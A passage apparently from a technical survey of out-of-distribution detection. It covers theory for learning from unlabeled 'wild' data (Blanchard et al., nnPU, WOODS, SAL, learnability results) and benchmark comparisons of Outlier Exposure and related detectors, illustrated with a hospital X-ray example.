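As before, $r = p_{\text{in}}/p_{\text{out}}$ is the density ratio at a given input. Dividing the mixture formula, $p_{\text{wild}} = (1-\pi)\,p_{\text{in}} + \pi\,p_{\text{out}}$, by $p_{\text{in}}$ gives

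$$\frac{p_{\text{wild}}}{p_{\text{in}}} = (1-\pi) + \frac{\pi}{r}$$

For any $\pi$ above 0 the right-hand side falls as $r$ rises. Ranking inputs by $p_{\text{in}}/p_{\text{wild}}$ is therefore the same as ranking them by $r$, which is the best possible ranking. A classifier trained to separate ID data from wild data, with equal weight on each, has the ideal output

$$q(x) = \frac{p_{\text{in}}}{p_{\text{in}}+p_{\text{wild}}} = \frac{1}{2-\pi+\pi/r}$$

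so its AUROC and FPR95 equal those of a classifier trained on pure outliers.

In *Semi-Supervised Novelty Detection*, Blanchard, Lee and Scott (2010) fix the share of ID inputs that the detector may flag, say 5%, and look for the detector that misses the fewest outliers within that limit. They show that this detector also accepts the fewest wild inputs within the same limit, so it can be found from an ID sample and a wild sample, without labeled outliers or knowledge of $\pi$. They contrast this with ordinary classification, where unlabeled data usually help only slightly because labels for both classes are already available.

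The argument applies only to scores that depend on $q$ alone. Contamination harms scores that also multiply in the classifier's confidence, even with unlimited data. Of the two X-rays from the previous section, A has a ratio of 1.5 and a clear diagnosis ($M = 0.95$), and B has a ratio of 9 and an ambiguous one ($M = 0.65$). An extra-class network trained on pure outliers gives B the higher $s_2$, 0.585 to A's 0.570. If engineers train it on wild data with $\pi = 0.1$, $q$ becomes 0.509 for A and 0.523 for B. These values are so close that $M$ determines the order, and A has the higher $s_2$, 0.48 to 0.34.

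### What contamination costs with finite data

Contamination squeezes the ideal outputs together, as the formula for $q$ shows:

| Density ratio $r$ | $\pi = 1$ | $\pi = 0.1$ | $\pi = 0.01$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.34 | 0.48 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.33 |

The ideal outputs for inputs with ratios of 10 and 0.1 differ by 0.82 when the outliers are pure, but by only 0.18 when a tenth of the wild data are outliers ($\pi = 0.1$). At $\pi = 0.01$ the gap is about 0.02, and a small estimation error can reverse their order. This loss of separation mainly affects near OOD inputs. A far OOD input with a ratio of 0.01 still stands out clearly at $\pi = 0.1$, and an input that never occurs among ID data has an ideal output of 0 at any $\pi$ above 0.

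The difficulty comes from chance variation in the counts. Suppose a certain hazy patch appears on 2% of ordinary X-rays and on 20% of X-rays of the new pneumonia, so that $r$ is 0.1. Among 1,000 archived X-rays, about 20 show the patch, compared with 200 in a pure set of 1,000 pneumonia images. In a wild batch of 1,000 with $\pi = 0.05$, the expected number is 950 × 0.02 + 50 × 0.2 = 29. Counts of this size vary by about 5 by chance, so the difference of 9 between the archive and the wild batch could easily be noise. With 100,000 images in each set, the counts are 2,000 and 2,900 and vary by about 50, so the difference of 900 is too large to be noise.

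The same example shows that wild data can reveal the presence of outliers that a density model cannot detect. Blanchard and colleagues note that a single outlier looks ordinary in a region where ID data are common, but many outliers make the region more crowded than ID data alone would.

Their bound on the extra misses contains the factor $1/\pi$. Suppose a detector respects the limit on false alarms but accepts one percentage point more of the batch than the best detector would. In a batch of 1,000 that is ten images. If all ten are outliers, and the batch holds only 50, the detector misses 20 percentage points more of the outliers than it needs to. When the detector comes from a limited family of classifiers, Blanchard and colleagues show that, with high probability,

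$$\text{extra misses} \;\le\; \frac{c}{\pi}\,(\varepsilon_n + \varepsilon_m)$$

where $n$ and $m$ are the numbers of ID and wild inputs and $c$ is a constant. The term $\varepsilon_k$ shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt{k}$ and grows with the family's VC dimension, a measure of how many different labellings the family can produce. Lowering $\pi$ from 0.5 to 0.05 multiplies the bound by ten, and it takes roughly a hundred times as much data to bring it back. This is an upper limit, and a real detector may do much better.

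The bound holds for any kind of outlier, provided the outliers come from the distribution in the mixture. Blanchard and colleagues let the family of classifiers grow with the sample, and the resulting procedure approaches the best possible performance for every outlier distribution. A detector that flags low-density inputs has no such guarantee and can do arbitrarily badly when outliers are not spread evenly. However, the procedure Blanchard and colleagues analyse minimises the number of errors directly, which can be computationally infeasible, so their experiments use simpler density estimates.

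### An unknown outlier fraction

When $\pi$ is 0, the batch holds no outliers. The classifier then has to separate two samples from the same distribution and can do no better than guessing. This matters in practice because a hospital will have many weeks with no new disease and may not know which weeks those are.

Blanchard and colleagues suggest mixing a small share of artificial, uniformly distributed points into the wild batch. If the batch has no real outliers, the artificial points make the detector density-based. If it does have real outliers, they increasingly outnumber the artificial points as the sample grows and the share shrinks. The share is hard to choose because the guarantee for $\pi = 0$ holds only if it shrinks slowly, while the guarantee for $\pi$ above 0 is stronger when it shrinks quickly. The artificial points need not be uniform, and for X-rays a modest number of surrogate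 outliers would probably work better than pixel noise.

The data do not determine $\pi$ either. A batch in which 5% of images show a disease unlike anything in the archive is statistically identical to one in which 10% show a new disease and half of those look exactly like ordinary X-rays. Blanchard and colleagues therefore define $\pi$ as the smallest fraction that could explain the difference between the archive and the batch. Any detector $f$ gives a lower limit on it:

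$$\pi \;\ge\; 1 - \frac{\text{share of wild inputs accepted by } f}{\text{share of ID inputs accepted by } f}$$

If a detector accepts 95% of ID inputs but only 91% of the batch, at least 1 − 0.91/0.95, or about 4%, of the batch must be outliers. With finite samples, one has to subtract a margin for chance. No upper limit below 100% holds for all distributions, because outliers can be arbitrarily hard to tell from ID data. A hospital can therefore use this comparison to become confident that the batch contains something new, but not to rule it out.

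### Learning from positive and unlabeled data

Machine learning researchers also study this problem as learning from positive and unlabeled data, or PU learning. Here the ID inputs are the labeled positives and the wild batch is the unlabeled set. Some early methods picked the unlabeled inputs most likely to be negative, trained a classifier on them, and repeated the process. Blanchard and colleagues describe these methods as heuristic and sensitive to the initial choice.

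A more principled approach estimates the loss that the classifier would have on pure outliers. Let $\ell_{\text{in}}$ be the loss on an input when its label is "ID" and $\ell_{\text{out}}$ the loss when its label is "outlier". The mixture formula implies

$$\pi\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{outliers}}[\ell_{\text{out}}] = \mathbb{E}_{\text{wild}}[\ell_{\text{out}}] - (1-\pi)\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{ID}}[\ell_{\text{out}}]$$

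Both terms on the right are averages over data the hospital has. Subtracting the ID term removes, on average, the contribution of the ordinary X-rays in the batch.

With a flexible network this estimate can go badly wrong. The left-hand side cannot be negative, because losses are not, but the estimate on the right can be. A network that memorises its training images can become extremely confident that the archived ones are ID, which makes $\ell_{\text{out}}$ on them enormous. If it averages 3.0 on the archive and 2.0 on the batch, with $\pi = 0.1$, the estimate is 2.0 − 0.9 × 3.0 = −0.7. Training would push it lower still, and the classifier would get worse on new images as its apparent loss improved. Kiryo and colleagues (2017) introduced the non-negative risk estimator, known as nnPU, to prevent this. It minimises

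$$(1-\pi)\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{ID}}[\ell_{\text{in}}] + \max\big\{0,\; \mathbb{E}_{\text{wild}}[\ell_{\text{out}}] - (1-\pi)\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{ID}}[\ell_{\text{out}}]\big\}$$

so that driving the estimate below zero brings no further reward. In their training algorithm, a batch of images that makes the estimate too negative triggers a step in the opposite direction, which undoes some of the memorising.

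With the correct $\pi$, cross-entropy loss and unlimited data, the output is the true probability that a wild input is ID, $(1-\pi)\,p_{\text{in}}/p_{\text{wild}}$. At $\pi = 0.1$, this is 0.99 when the ratio of ID to OOD density is 10, and 0.47 when the ratio is 0.1. The output ranks inputs in the same order as the plain classifier of ID against wild data, so any advantage in AUROC must come from how the two methods behave on finite data.

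The drawback is that someone has to supply $\pi$. If the true value is 0.1 and the engineers enter 0.2, the ideal outputs become 0.88 and 0.42, which are wrong as probabilities but still in the right order. Entering 0.05 is worse, because the ideal output at a ratio of 10 would then be 1.04, which is impossible, and the corrected weight on the outlier label is negative at every input with a ratio above 2. Overestimating $\pi$ therefore seems safer than underestimating it, at least in the ideal case. Estimating $\pi$ from the data is also limited, because the data determine only its smallest possible value.

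### The guarantee behind WOODS

WOODS, by Katz-Samuels and colleagues, adapts the approach of Blanchard and colleagues to neural networks and needs no estimate of $\pi$. One network both classifies inputs and detects outliers. Training minimises the share of wild inputs that the network accepts as ID, subject to a limit $\alpha$ on the detection loss for ID data and a limit $\tau$ on the classification loss. Error counts provide no gradient for training a neural network, so WOODS replaces each count with a sigmoid $\sigma$, a smooth curve from 0 to 1. Much of the older proof still applies because $\sigma(z)+\sigma(-z)=1$, just as the shares of inputs accepted and flagged add up to one.

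Katz-Samuels and colleagues show that, with high probability, the trained model satisfies

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{loss on outliers} &\le \text{best possible} + \frac{c_1}{\pi}(\varepsilon_n+\varepsilon_m)\\
\text{detection loss on ID data} &\le \alpha + c_2\,\varepsilon_n\\
\text{classification loss} &\le \tau + c_3\,\varepsilon_n
\end{aligned}$$

where the $c$'s are constants. Only the bound on outliers contains $1/\pi$. A batch with few outliers therefore weakens the guarantee on detection but not the guarantees on false alarms and diagnosis.

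The proof covers a main classifier with two classes, while the experiments use networks with ten or a hundred. It also assumes that some setting of the network achieves the lowest possible loss on outliers while its loss on ID data exactly equals the permitted limit and it meets the limit on classification.

A more serious gap concerns $\varepsilon_n$ and $\varepsilon_m$, which include the network's Rademacher complexity, a measure of how well it can fit random labels. For a simple model, that ability fades as the sample grows, and the bound tightens. Large neural networks can often fit random labels on their entire training set, so the complexity stays high and the bound is uninformative. Katz-Samuels and colleagues concede this, but argue that their training constrains the network in practice. They penalise large weights, start from a trained classifier with a small learning rate, and require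 the network to keep classifying well, which they conjecture also helps with detection. These are plausible reasons to expect the method to work, but they do not close the gap in the theory.

The theory is stronger for choosing between models that are already trained. Suppose the hospital has trained ten detectors with different settings. It can set each threshold to flag 5% of held-out ID images and choose the detector that flags the most images in a held-out wild batch. Katz-Samuels and colleagues show that the older bound covers this procedure. Ten fixed models with adjustable thresholds form a very simple family, so the bound can be informative even though each model is a large network. Engineers can also use this procedure to tune a detector without labelled examples of the disease, although the factor $1/\pi$ still applies.

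### Filtering first: the bounds for SAL

Another strategy is to remove most of the ordinary images before training. Du, Fang and colleagues (2024) analyse one such method, SAL ("separate and learn"), in *How Does Unlabeled Data Provably Help Out-of-Distribution Detection?* SAL scores each wild input by the gradient of the classifier's loss, which describes how training on that input would change the network's weights. It keeps the inputs whose gradients stand out in the direction where the batch's gradients vary most, then trains an outlier classifier to separate ID data from these candidates.

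A filter that lets through 5% of ID inputs would keep about 48 of the 950 ordinary X-rays in the batch. If it also caught 40 of the 50 pneumonia images, outliers would make up 45% of the candidates, up from 5% of the batch. But any kind of outlier that the filter always discards is missing from the candidates, so even an ideal classifier trained on them would accept it as ID.

Du and colleagues bound both kinds of filtering error, ID inputs kept and outliers discarded, and then bound the final classifier's loss. The loss exceeds the best possible by at most the sum of

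- a term for the outliers that the filter discards even with unlimited data,
- a term proportional to $\frac{1-\pi}{\pi}R^*$, where $R^*$ is the lowest loss that the main classifier could achieve on ID data,
- terms that shrink as the ID and wild samples grow.

The $R^*$ term does not shrink with more data. If some known diseases are hard to diagnose even with the best classifier, the filter may keep X-rays of those diseases, and when $\pi$ is small they can outnumber the real outliers. The bound of Blanchard and colleagues has no term that persists as the data grows, but it applies to a procedure that nobody can run on a large network.

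The proof assumes that the weights stay within a bounded region, that the loss changes smoothly with them, and that both samples are large compared with the number of weights. Taken literally, the last assumption is nowhere near true in the experiments, where Du and colleagues train a network with roughly two million weights on 25,000 labelled images.

Finally, the wild data must differ enough from the ID data in their average gradient. For every classifier that does well on ID data, the difference has to exceed some value $\zeta$, and the term for discarded outliers disappears if

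$$\zeta \ge 2.011\sqrt{8\beta R^*} + 1.011\sqrt{\pi}$$

where $\beta$ measures how abruptly the gradient can change. The condition may seem to get easier as $\pi$ falls, because $\sqrt{\pi}$ falls too. But a batch with few outliers also differs less from the archive. Since average gradients mix in the same proportions as the data, the difference between ID and wild data is $\pi$ times the difference between ID data and pure outliers. Even with $R^* = 0$, the difference for pure outliers must therefore exceed about $1/\sqrt{\pi}$, which is 3.2 at $\pi = 0.1$ and 10 at $\pi = 0.01$. Du and colleagues report that the conditions hold easily in their tests. It is much less clear that they would hold for a rare disease whose X-rays resemble familiar ones.

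### What ID data alone can guarantee

All these guarantees depend on having a sample that contains the outliers. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) extend their 2022 conference paper, *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, and study what an algorithm can achieve when it trains only on labelled ID data. They call detection learnable if some algorithm approaches the performance of the best detector in a given family as the ID sample grows, at a rate that holds for every combination of ID and outlier distributions under consideration. They prove results for AUROC and for risk, the average loss when each input must receive a known class or the label "outlier".

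If the combinations include all possible distributions, detection is not learnable by either measure. Overlap between ID data and outliers is enough to cause the failure. Suppose 90% of ordinary X-rays are sharp and 10% are hazy, and a new disease might produce only hazy images or only sharp ones. The archive is the same in both cases, so an algorithm that uses only the archive returns the same detector. If that detector ranks sharp images as more ID-like, its AUROC is 0.95, the best possible, when the disease produces hazy images, but 0.45 when it produces sharp ones. The opposite ranking gives 0.05 and 0.55, respectively. A larger archive would not help, because it would still contain no information about which kind of image the disease produces.

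A wild batch does contain that information. When $\pi = 0.05$, hazy images make up 14.5% of the batch if the disease is hazy and 9.5% if it is sharp, compared with 10% of the archive. The impossibility theorem therefore does not contradict Blanchard and colleagues, because their detector has data that the theorem's setting excludes.

Fang and colleagues also prove that detection can be impossible to learn even when ID data and outliers occupy separate regions. A finite set of examples does not show exactly where the ID region ends, and outliers may begin just beyond it. For detectors built from fully connected neural networks, they show that detection is learnable in the separate case if and only if the set of possible inputs is finite. The set of possible digital images is finite, but so large that the result offers little practical assurance.

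Detection becomes learnable under narrower assumptions. One is that the ID distribution comes from a finite list, which Fang and colleagues consider realistic because people work with a finite number of datasets. Detection is then learnable in terms of risk exactly when a compatibility condition holds. Roughly, a single detector must come close to the best possible for all the outlier distributions that could accompany the same ID data. The two hypothetical diseases above violate this condition. Fang and colleagues conclude that detection is learnable for images when outliers differ clearly from ID data in both content and style (far OOD), and that nobody should expect one algorithm to work everywhere.

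Some of the negative results depend on requiring one convergence rate for all distributions. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* also considers non-uniform learnability, where the amount of data needed may depend on the distribution, and shows that several of the negative results then become positive. This weaker guarantee is less useful to a hospital, which would know that its detector will eventually be good but not how many X-rays that takes.

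### When later outliers differ from the batch

The bounds for wild data apply only to outliers drawn from the same distribution as those in the mixture. If a kind of image never occurs among the batch's outliers, $p_{\text{out}}$ is 0 for those images, and the ideal output is $1/(2-\pi)$, the highest possible value, wherever ID data occur. Suppose this week's disease is hazy and next month's is sharp. A detector trained on this week's batch learns to rank sharp images as more ID-like, and its AUROC on next month's disease is 0.45.

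The drop can be large in practice. In one test by Katz-Samuels and colleagues, the ID data were photographs in 100 classes and $\pi$ was 0.1. WOODS had an FPR95 of 0.5% on images of house numbers when the wild data contained such images, and 72% when the wild data contained miscellaneous web images instead.

WOODS scores inputs by the energy of the main classifier's logits, which separates some outliers from ID data even without outlier training. Katz-Samuels and colleagues also tried a separate output trained only for detection. It did better on outliers like those in the batch, but they expect it to do worse when the outliers change because, without outliers to learn from, it would be no better than guessing. The argument for $s_2$ over $s_1$ is similar, and no theorem supports either argument for arbitrary new outliers.

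A hospital can avoid the problem by using each week's detector to search only that week's images, so that any outliers to be found are already in the training batch. Blanchard and colleagues note that their results extend to this use.

Even this kind of weekly review relies on the ordinary X-rays in the batch having the same distribution as the archive. If the hospital installs a new scanner whose images look different from all the archived ones, $p_{\text{in}}$ is 0 for those images, and so is the ideal output. The detector would then rank healthy patients from the new scanner below pneumonia patients from the old one. A test for $\pi = 0$ has the same weakness. As Blanchard and colleagues point out, it is equivalent to testing whether two samples come from the same distribution, so a positive result could be due to a new scanner rather than a new disease.

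## Experiments with a known set of outliers

No theorem guarantees that a classifier trained on surrogate outliers will also detect other kinds. Researchers test whether it does by training with a labelled dataset as ID data and a large collection of other inputs as surrogates, then measuring detection on outliers from datasets not used in training. In most of these tests, the surrogates greatly improve detection of far OOD inputs. They often improve detection of near OOD inputs only slightly, unless the surrogates come from the same source as the ID data.

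### Outlier Exposure on images and text

Hendrycks and colleagues trained ordinary classifiers and then fine-tuned a copy of each with the OE loss. Three of the image classifiers used 32 × 32 pixel images from SVHN (house numbers), CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (photographs in 10 and 100 classes). Their surrogates came from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of web images of the same size. For two classifiers of larger images, the surrogates came from ImageNet-22K, which has about 22,000 classes, excluding the images in the standard 1,000-class ImageNet. The surrogates for the text classifiers were sentences from Wikipedia. Fine-tuning took only five or ten passes through the ID data for images and two for text.

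AUROC rose for every classifier. Each figure below averages eight to ten kinds of test outlier.

| ID data | Surrogates | Softmax baseline | After OE |
|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers (SVHN) | Tiny Images | 0.980 | 1.000 |
| CIFAR-10 | Tiny Images | 0.893 | 0.978 |
| CIFAR-100 | Tiny Images | 0.731 | 0.879 |
| Tiny ImageNet, 200 classes | ImageNet-22K | 0.649 | 0.922 |
| Places365, photographs of scenes | ImageNet-22K | 0.665 | 0.906 |
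| Newsgroup posts, 20 topics | Wikipedia | 0.827 | 0.977 |
| Questions, 50 types | Wikipedia | 0.821 | 0.993 |
| Film reviews, positive or negative | Wikipedia | 0.616 | 0.893 |

The surrogates helped even when they did not resemble the test outliers. Fine-tuning on web photographs made the house-number classifier better at flagging icons and emojis, raising AUROC from 0.964 to 0.998. This is the best evidence that example outliers don't have to cover everything that might turn up, at least when the ID data are as distinctive as house numbers.

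The near-OOD results are much less impressive. With CIFAR-100 as the ID data and CIFAR-10 as the test outliers, OE raised the AUROC only from 0.754 to 0.757. For the scene classifier, tested on 69 kinds of scene missing from its training data, the AUROC rose from 0.615 to 0.631. Two other near-OOD tests showed larger gains, from 0.879 to 0.933 for the CIFAR-10 classifier on CIFAR-100 images and from 0.728 to 0.979 for the Tiny ImageNet classifier on 800 other ImageNet classes. But in both of these, the surrogates came from the same large collection as the test outliers, which makes the test considerably easier.

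Part of the remaining error came from the score, because the maximum softmax probability reflects only one class. Replacing it with the cross-entropy between the uniform distribution and the prediction, which depends on every class, raised the average AUROC on Tiny ImageNet from 0.92 to 0.95. The change adds no meaningful overhead and helped most on datasets with many classes.

### Which surrogates to collect

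The variety of the training outliers mattered more than their number. Hendrycks and colleagues exposed a CIFAR-10 classifier to different numbers of CIFAR-100 classes and measured the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR), which is similar to AUROC but depends on how rare the outliers are. Ten classes gave an AUPR of 78.5%, 30 gave 85.1% and 50 gave 85.3%, and adding more classes beyond 50 barely helped. Using the ten classes of CIFAR-10 as outliers for a CIFAR-100 classifier hardly improved on the baseline, but cutting 80 Million Tiny Images to 50,000 pictures made a negligible difference.

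The exact source of the outliers can matter little. For the film reviews, replacing Wikipedia with books from Project Gutenberg changed the AUROC from 0.893 to 0.901. For text, it did matter whether the Wikipedia sentences were preprocessed to look more like the ID data. Without this step, the network could use superficial differences to tell which set a sentence came from, and the detector was weaker.

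Training on surrogates that are hard to tell from ID data has had mixed results. When Hendrycks and colleagues gave difficult surrogates more weight, detection improved on the hardest outliers and got slightly worse on noise. Chen and colleagues (2021) later selected difficult surrogates to train an extra-class network called NTOM. In tests by Bitterwolf and colleagues, NTOM detected far outliers very well but did poorly on near ones. With CIFAR-100 as ID data, it accepted 90.6% of CIFAR-10 images, compared with 79.8% for OE. The two methods used different network designs, so the choice of surrogates may not explain the whole gap.

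### A like-for-like comparison

Results from different papers are hard to compare because the networks, training schedules and surrogates vary. Bitterwolf and colleagues held most of these fixed. They trained the same network design, a 40-layer Wide ResNet, for 100 passes through CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100. The surrogates were about nine million photographs from OpenImages, resized to 32 × 32 pixels. No method had access to the test outliers for training or tuning.

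Two detectors did not follow the common schedule. The energy detector started from the plain classifier and was trained for ten more passes with outliers. The Mahalanobis detector used networks published by its authors, with OpenImages for tuning. Differences between the other rows should mostly reflect the training loss and the score.

The table shows FPR95 in percent, with CIFAR-10 as ID data. A random score would get 95. CelebA contains photographs of faces. The mean also includes results on images of classrooms and two kinds of artificial noise.

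| Detector | Mean of 7 sets | SVHN | CelebA | Tiny Images | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain classifier | 53.0 | 47.9 | 76.0 | 53.4 | 60.4 |
| Mahalanobis | 36.7 | 21.0 | 80.7 | 48.9 | 57.2 |
| Energy training | 18.6 | 10.4 | 0.2 | 54.0 | 65.6 |
| Outlier Exposure | 15.2 | 9.6 | 0.5 | 42.3 | 54.1 |
| Extra class, outlier output only ($s_1$) | 18.8 | 2.4 | 1.0 | 56.4 | 72.0 |
| Extra class, known-class probability ($s_2$) | 16.5 | 7.5 | 6.3 | 44.6 | 55.2 |
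| Separate binary classifier | 23.5 | 6.2 | 8.7 | 65.8 | 83.8 |
| Binary classifier sharing the main network | 19.6 | 4.7 | 0.9 | 53.9 | 77.5 |
| The shared pair combined ($s_2$) | 16.0 | 8.6 | 1.8 | 42.8 | 58.8 |

Every method that uses surrogates has a better mean than the plain classifier, and OE's is slightly ahead of the others. The results differ by kind of outlier, however. The separate binary classifier accepts only 6.2% of house numbers, an eighth of what the plain classifier accepts. But it accepts 83.8% of CIFAR-100 images, with an AUROC of 0.586, while the plain classifier, which was never trained on outliers, accepts 60.4%, with an AUROC of 0.896. Choosing the binary classifier for its mean of 23.5 would therefore make near-OOD detection much worse.

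OE's advantage on near OOD is also small. On CIFAR-100 images, it lowers the FPR95 from 60.4 to 54.1 and raises the AUROC only from 0.896 to 0.900. CIFAR-100 and Tiny Images account for about 90% of OE's remaining error across the seven sets, because it makes almost no mistakes on faces, classrooms or noise.

With CIFAR-100 as ID data the split is wider still:

| Detector | Mean of 6 sets | SVHN | CIFAR-10 |
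|---|---|---|---|
| Plain classifier | 67.6 | 75.5 | 80.6 |
| Mahalanobis | 53.9 | 54.4 | 85.4 |
| Energy training | 35.9 | 39.5 | 92.8 |
| Outlier Exposure | 35.0 | 47.4 | 84.6 |
| Separate binary classifier | 32.5 | 14.3 | 96.5 |
| Binary classifier sharing the main network | 31.9 | 10.8 | 95.3 |
| The shared pair combined ($s_2$) | 33.0 | 37.3 | 82.7 |

The two binary classifiers have the best means in this table, but they are no better than random on CIFAR-10 images. None of the detectors trained on surrogates matches the plain classifier on CIFAR-10. Excellent results on house numbers offset this in the average, but they would not help a hospital that needs to detect a new kind of pneumonia.

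How a method incorporates the classifier's confidence makes little difference. Hendrycks and colleagues found networks with an extra reject class less competitive than OE, but the two perform almost equally well when trained on the same schedule. Over five training runs on CIFAR-10, the mean FPR95 was 15.5 for OE and 16.0 for the extra class with $s_2$, with standard deviations of 0.3 and 0.6. When the extra class was scored by its outlier output alone, the mean was 19.2, so leaving out class confidence worsens detection by far more than chance variation would explain.

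### Why near outliers need the main classifier

The binary classifier has learned its own task almost perfectly, accepting 0.00% of held-out OpenImages photographs. But that task is to reject images from OpenImages, and CIFAR-100 images show unknown classes without coming from OpenImages. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 come from the same web collection, so a CIFAR-100 picture of a wolf has the same framing and processing as a CIFAR-10 picture of a dog. If framing and processing are what separate CIFAR-10 from OpenImages, the density ratio of ID data to surrogates is high for the wolf, and even an ideal binary classifier would accept it, as in the hazy X-ray problem from the theory.

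Unlike the binary classifier, a classifier trained to distinguish ten classes has to use what the picture shows, so it should be less confident in the label "dog" for a wolf than for a dog. Multiplying the binary output by this confidence, as $s_2$ does, can therefore correct it.

Sharing one network between the two tasks helps for a different reason. The binary output must then use features that also distinguish cats from dogs, so the network can't rely only on traces of image processing. Bitterwolf and colleagues tested sharing and combining separately, so we can see what each contributes. The figures are again FPR95 with CIFAR-10 as ID data, and the combined rows use $s_3$.

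| | CelebA | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Binary output, separate networks | 8.7 | 83.8 |
| Binary output, shared network | 0.9 | 77.5 |
| Combined with class confidence, separate networks | 26.9 | 60.0 |
| Combined with class confidence, shared network | 1.9 | 58.7 |

On near OOD, class confidence accounts for nearly all of the improvement. Adding it to the separate binary classifier lowers the FPR95 by 24 points, while sharing a network without adding class confidence lowers it by 6. On faces, class confidence makes detection worse when the networks are separate, because the plain classifier is often confident about faces. Sharing a network removes most of this effect. It also improves the main classifier's softmax score, which has a mean FPR95 of 29.3 when used alone, compared with 53.0 for a classifier trained by itself, even though the main classifier's own loss has no term for outliers.

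On near OOD, adding class confidence mostly recovers the performance lost with the binary output. The best combined score accepts 58.7% of CIFAR-100 images, only slightly fewer than the plain classifier's 60.4%.

The training weight on the surrogates affects this balance. In OE with CIFAR-10, raising the weight from 0.1 to 1 lowered the FPR95 on house numbers from 13.3 to 9.6 but raised it on CIFAR-100 images from 48.4 to 54.1. A larger weight makes the score depend less on class confidence.

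### Surrogates from the same source as the ID data

If the source of the images is the problem, surrogates from CIFAR's own source should fix it. Bitterwolf and colleagues repeated the comparison with 80 Million Tiny Images, which its creators have since withdrawn because it contains offensive pictures. These are the near-OOD results with each set of surrogates:

| FPR95 (%) | CIFAR-10 as ID, OpenImages | CIFAR-10 as ID, Tiny Images | CIFAR-100 as ID, OpenImages | CIFAR-100 as ID, Tiny Images |
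|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain classifier | 60.4 | 62.9 | 80.6 | 82.0 |
| Outlier Exposure | 54.1 | 26.1 | 84.6 | 79.8 |
| Binary classifier sharing the main network | 77.5 | 24.7 | 95.3 | 82.5 |
| The shared pair combined ($s_2$) | 58.8 | 24.2 | 82.7 | 81.0 |

The plain classifier uses no surrogates, so the small changes in its results come from a slightly different training recipe. With CIFAR-10 as ID data, the binary classifier's FPR95 falls from 77.5 to 24.7, and class confidence no longer adds much. The theory predicts this when test outliers resemble the training outliers.

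With CIFAR-100 as ID data, even these surrogates hardly help. One possible reason is that training treats every image in the collection as an outlier, although many presumably show one of the 100 classes, even with the CIFAR images themselves removed. The 100 classes also cover more kinds of images, so outliers are more likely to resemble one of them. For example, a CIFAR-10 "truck" is hard to tell from a CIFAR-100 "pickup truck", however the classifier is trained.

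For the hospital, the equivalent of Tiny Images would be a large store of X-rays from its own machines showing conditions outside the classifier's list. Ordinary web photographs would be more like OpenImages, or even less useful. Bitterwolf and colleagues also trained with house numbers as the only surrogate outliers for CIFAR-10. The shared binary classifier separated house numbers from CIFAR-10 perfectly but accepted 77.0% of CIFAR-100 images. OE accepted 60.6%, about the same as the plain classifier.

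### How few outliers are enough

A few hundred surrogates can be plenty when the ID data are simple. Liznerski, Ruff and colleagues (2022), in *Exposing Outlier Exposure*, took one class of a dataset as ID data and tested on all its other classes. There are no class labels in this setting, so the detector has no classifier confidence to fall back on. They compared an ordinary binary classifier with a "hypersphere" classifier, which maps each input to a point $\phi(x)$ and minimises

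$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{ID}}\big[\|\phi(x)\|^2\big] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{outliers}}\big[-\log\big(1-e^{-\|\phi(x)\|^2}\big)\big]$$

when both groups have equal weight. The left-hand term pulls ID inputs towards the origin. The right-hand term pushes outliers away from it: an outlier at a squared distance of 0.1 has a loss of 2.35, and one at a squared distance of 3 has a loss of 0.05. The detector accepts inputs whose points fall inside a ball. An ordinary binary classifier accepts everything on one side of a flat boundary in its feature space, however far from the ID data, so one would expect it to need outliers from all directions.

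With the full set of surrogates, the binary classifier reached an AUROC of 0.961 on CIFAR-10 and 0.977 on 30 ImageNet classes, slightly ahead of the hypersphere classifier at 0.959 and 0.973. On the ImageNet classes, about 256 random surrogates were enough to beat the best earlier result, 0.916. The hypersphere classifier did better only with fewer than about 8 surrogates on CIFAR-10 and fewer than about 32 on ImageNet.

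Liznerski and colleagues trained with just one outlier image. On ten ImageNet classes, the hypersphere classifier had an AUROC of 0.793 with the best image they found and 0.392 with the worst. The binary classifier had 0.755 and 0.263. They found these images by searching for extreme results on the test data, so nobody could pick the best one in practice. Still, the range shows how much the choice of image matters when there are few training outliers. The worst images often had colours similar to the ID class, which suggests that collecting only near outliers is risky when there are few of them.

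The figure of 256 doesn't apply to a typical classifier. When Liznerski and colleagues reversed the test and treated all classes but one as ID data, both methods needed more surrogates to do well. A hospital's archive of many known diseases is closer to this reversed case. The binary classifier also needed many surrogates on simple greyscale images of digits and clothing, where the hypersphere classifier performed well with almost any number.

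### Accuracy on the known classes

Training a classifier to be unsure about outliers usually does little harm to its accuracy on its main task. Hendrycks and colleagues chose the weight on the surrogates partly to limit this harm, and fine-tuning raised the error on CIFAR-10 only from 5.16% to 5.27%. Training with surrogates from the start lowered the error to 4.26% and also improved detection, but it takes longer than fine-tuning and sometimes needs more memory.

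Energy fine-tuning reduced accuracy more in the tests by Bitterwolf and colleagues, from 77.2% to 73.5% on CIFAR-100 with OpenImages as surrogates. The extra class and the shared binary classifier, both trained from scratch, increased it slightly, to 77.6% and 77.4%. Bitterwolf and colleagues attribute such gains to better features. Using house numbers as surrogates brought no such gain, which makes sense because the features that distinguish digits are of little use for identifying animals.

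A team that can't risk changing its classifier can keep using it and take only the binary output from a second, shared network. On CIFAR-10 this combination had a mean FPR95 of 16.0, practically the same as using the shared network for everything, and the classifier's accuracy does not change. It requires two passes per input.

The choice of method matters far more when labels are scarce. Bitterwolf and colleagues kept the labels of only a tenth of CIFAR-10. OE, which could train only on the labelled images, had 72.5% accuracy and a mean FPR95 of 86.4. The shared network, which could also train its binary output on the unlabelled ID images, had 86.7% accuracy and an FPR95 of 28.4. Hospitals often have many more images than reliable labels, so the ability to use unlabelled images may be the most practical argument for a binary output.

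### Artificial outliers

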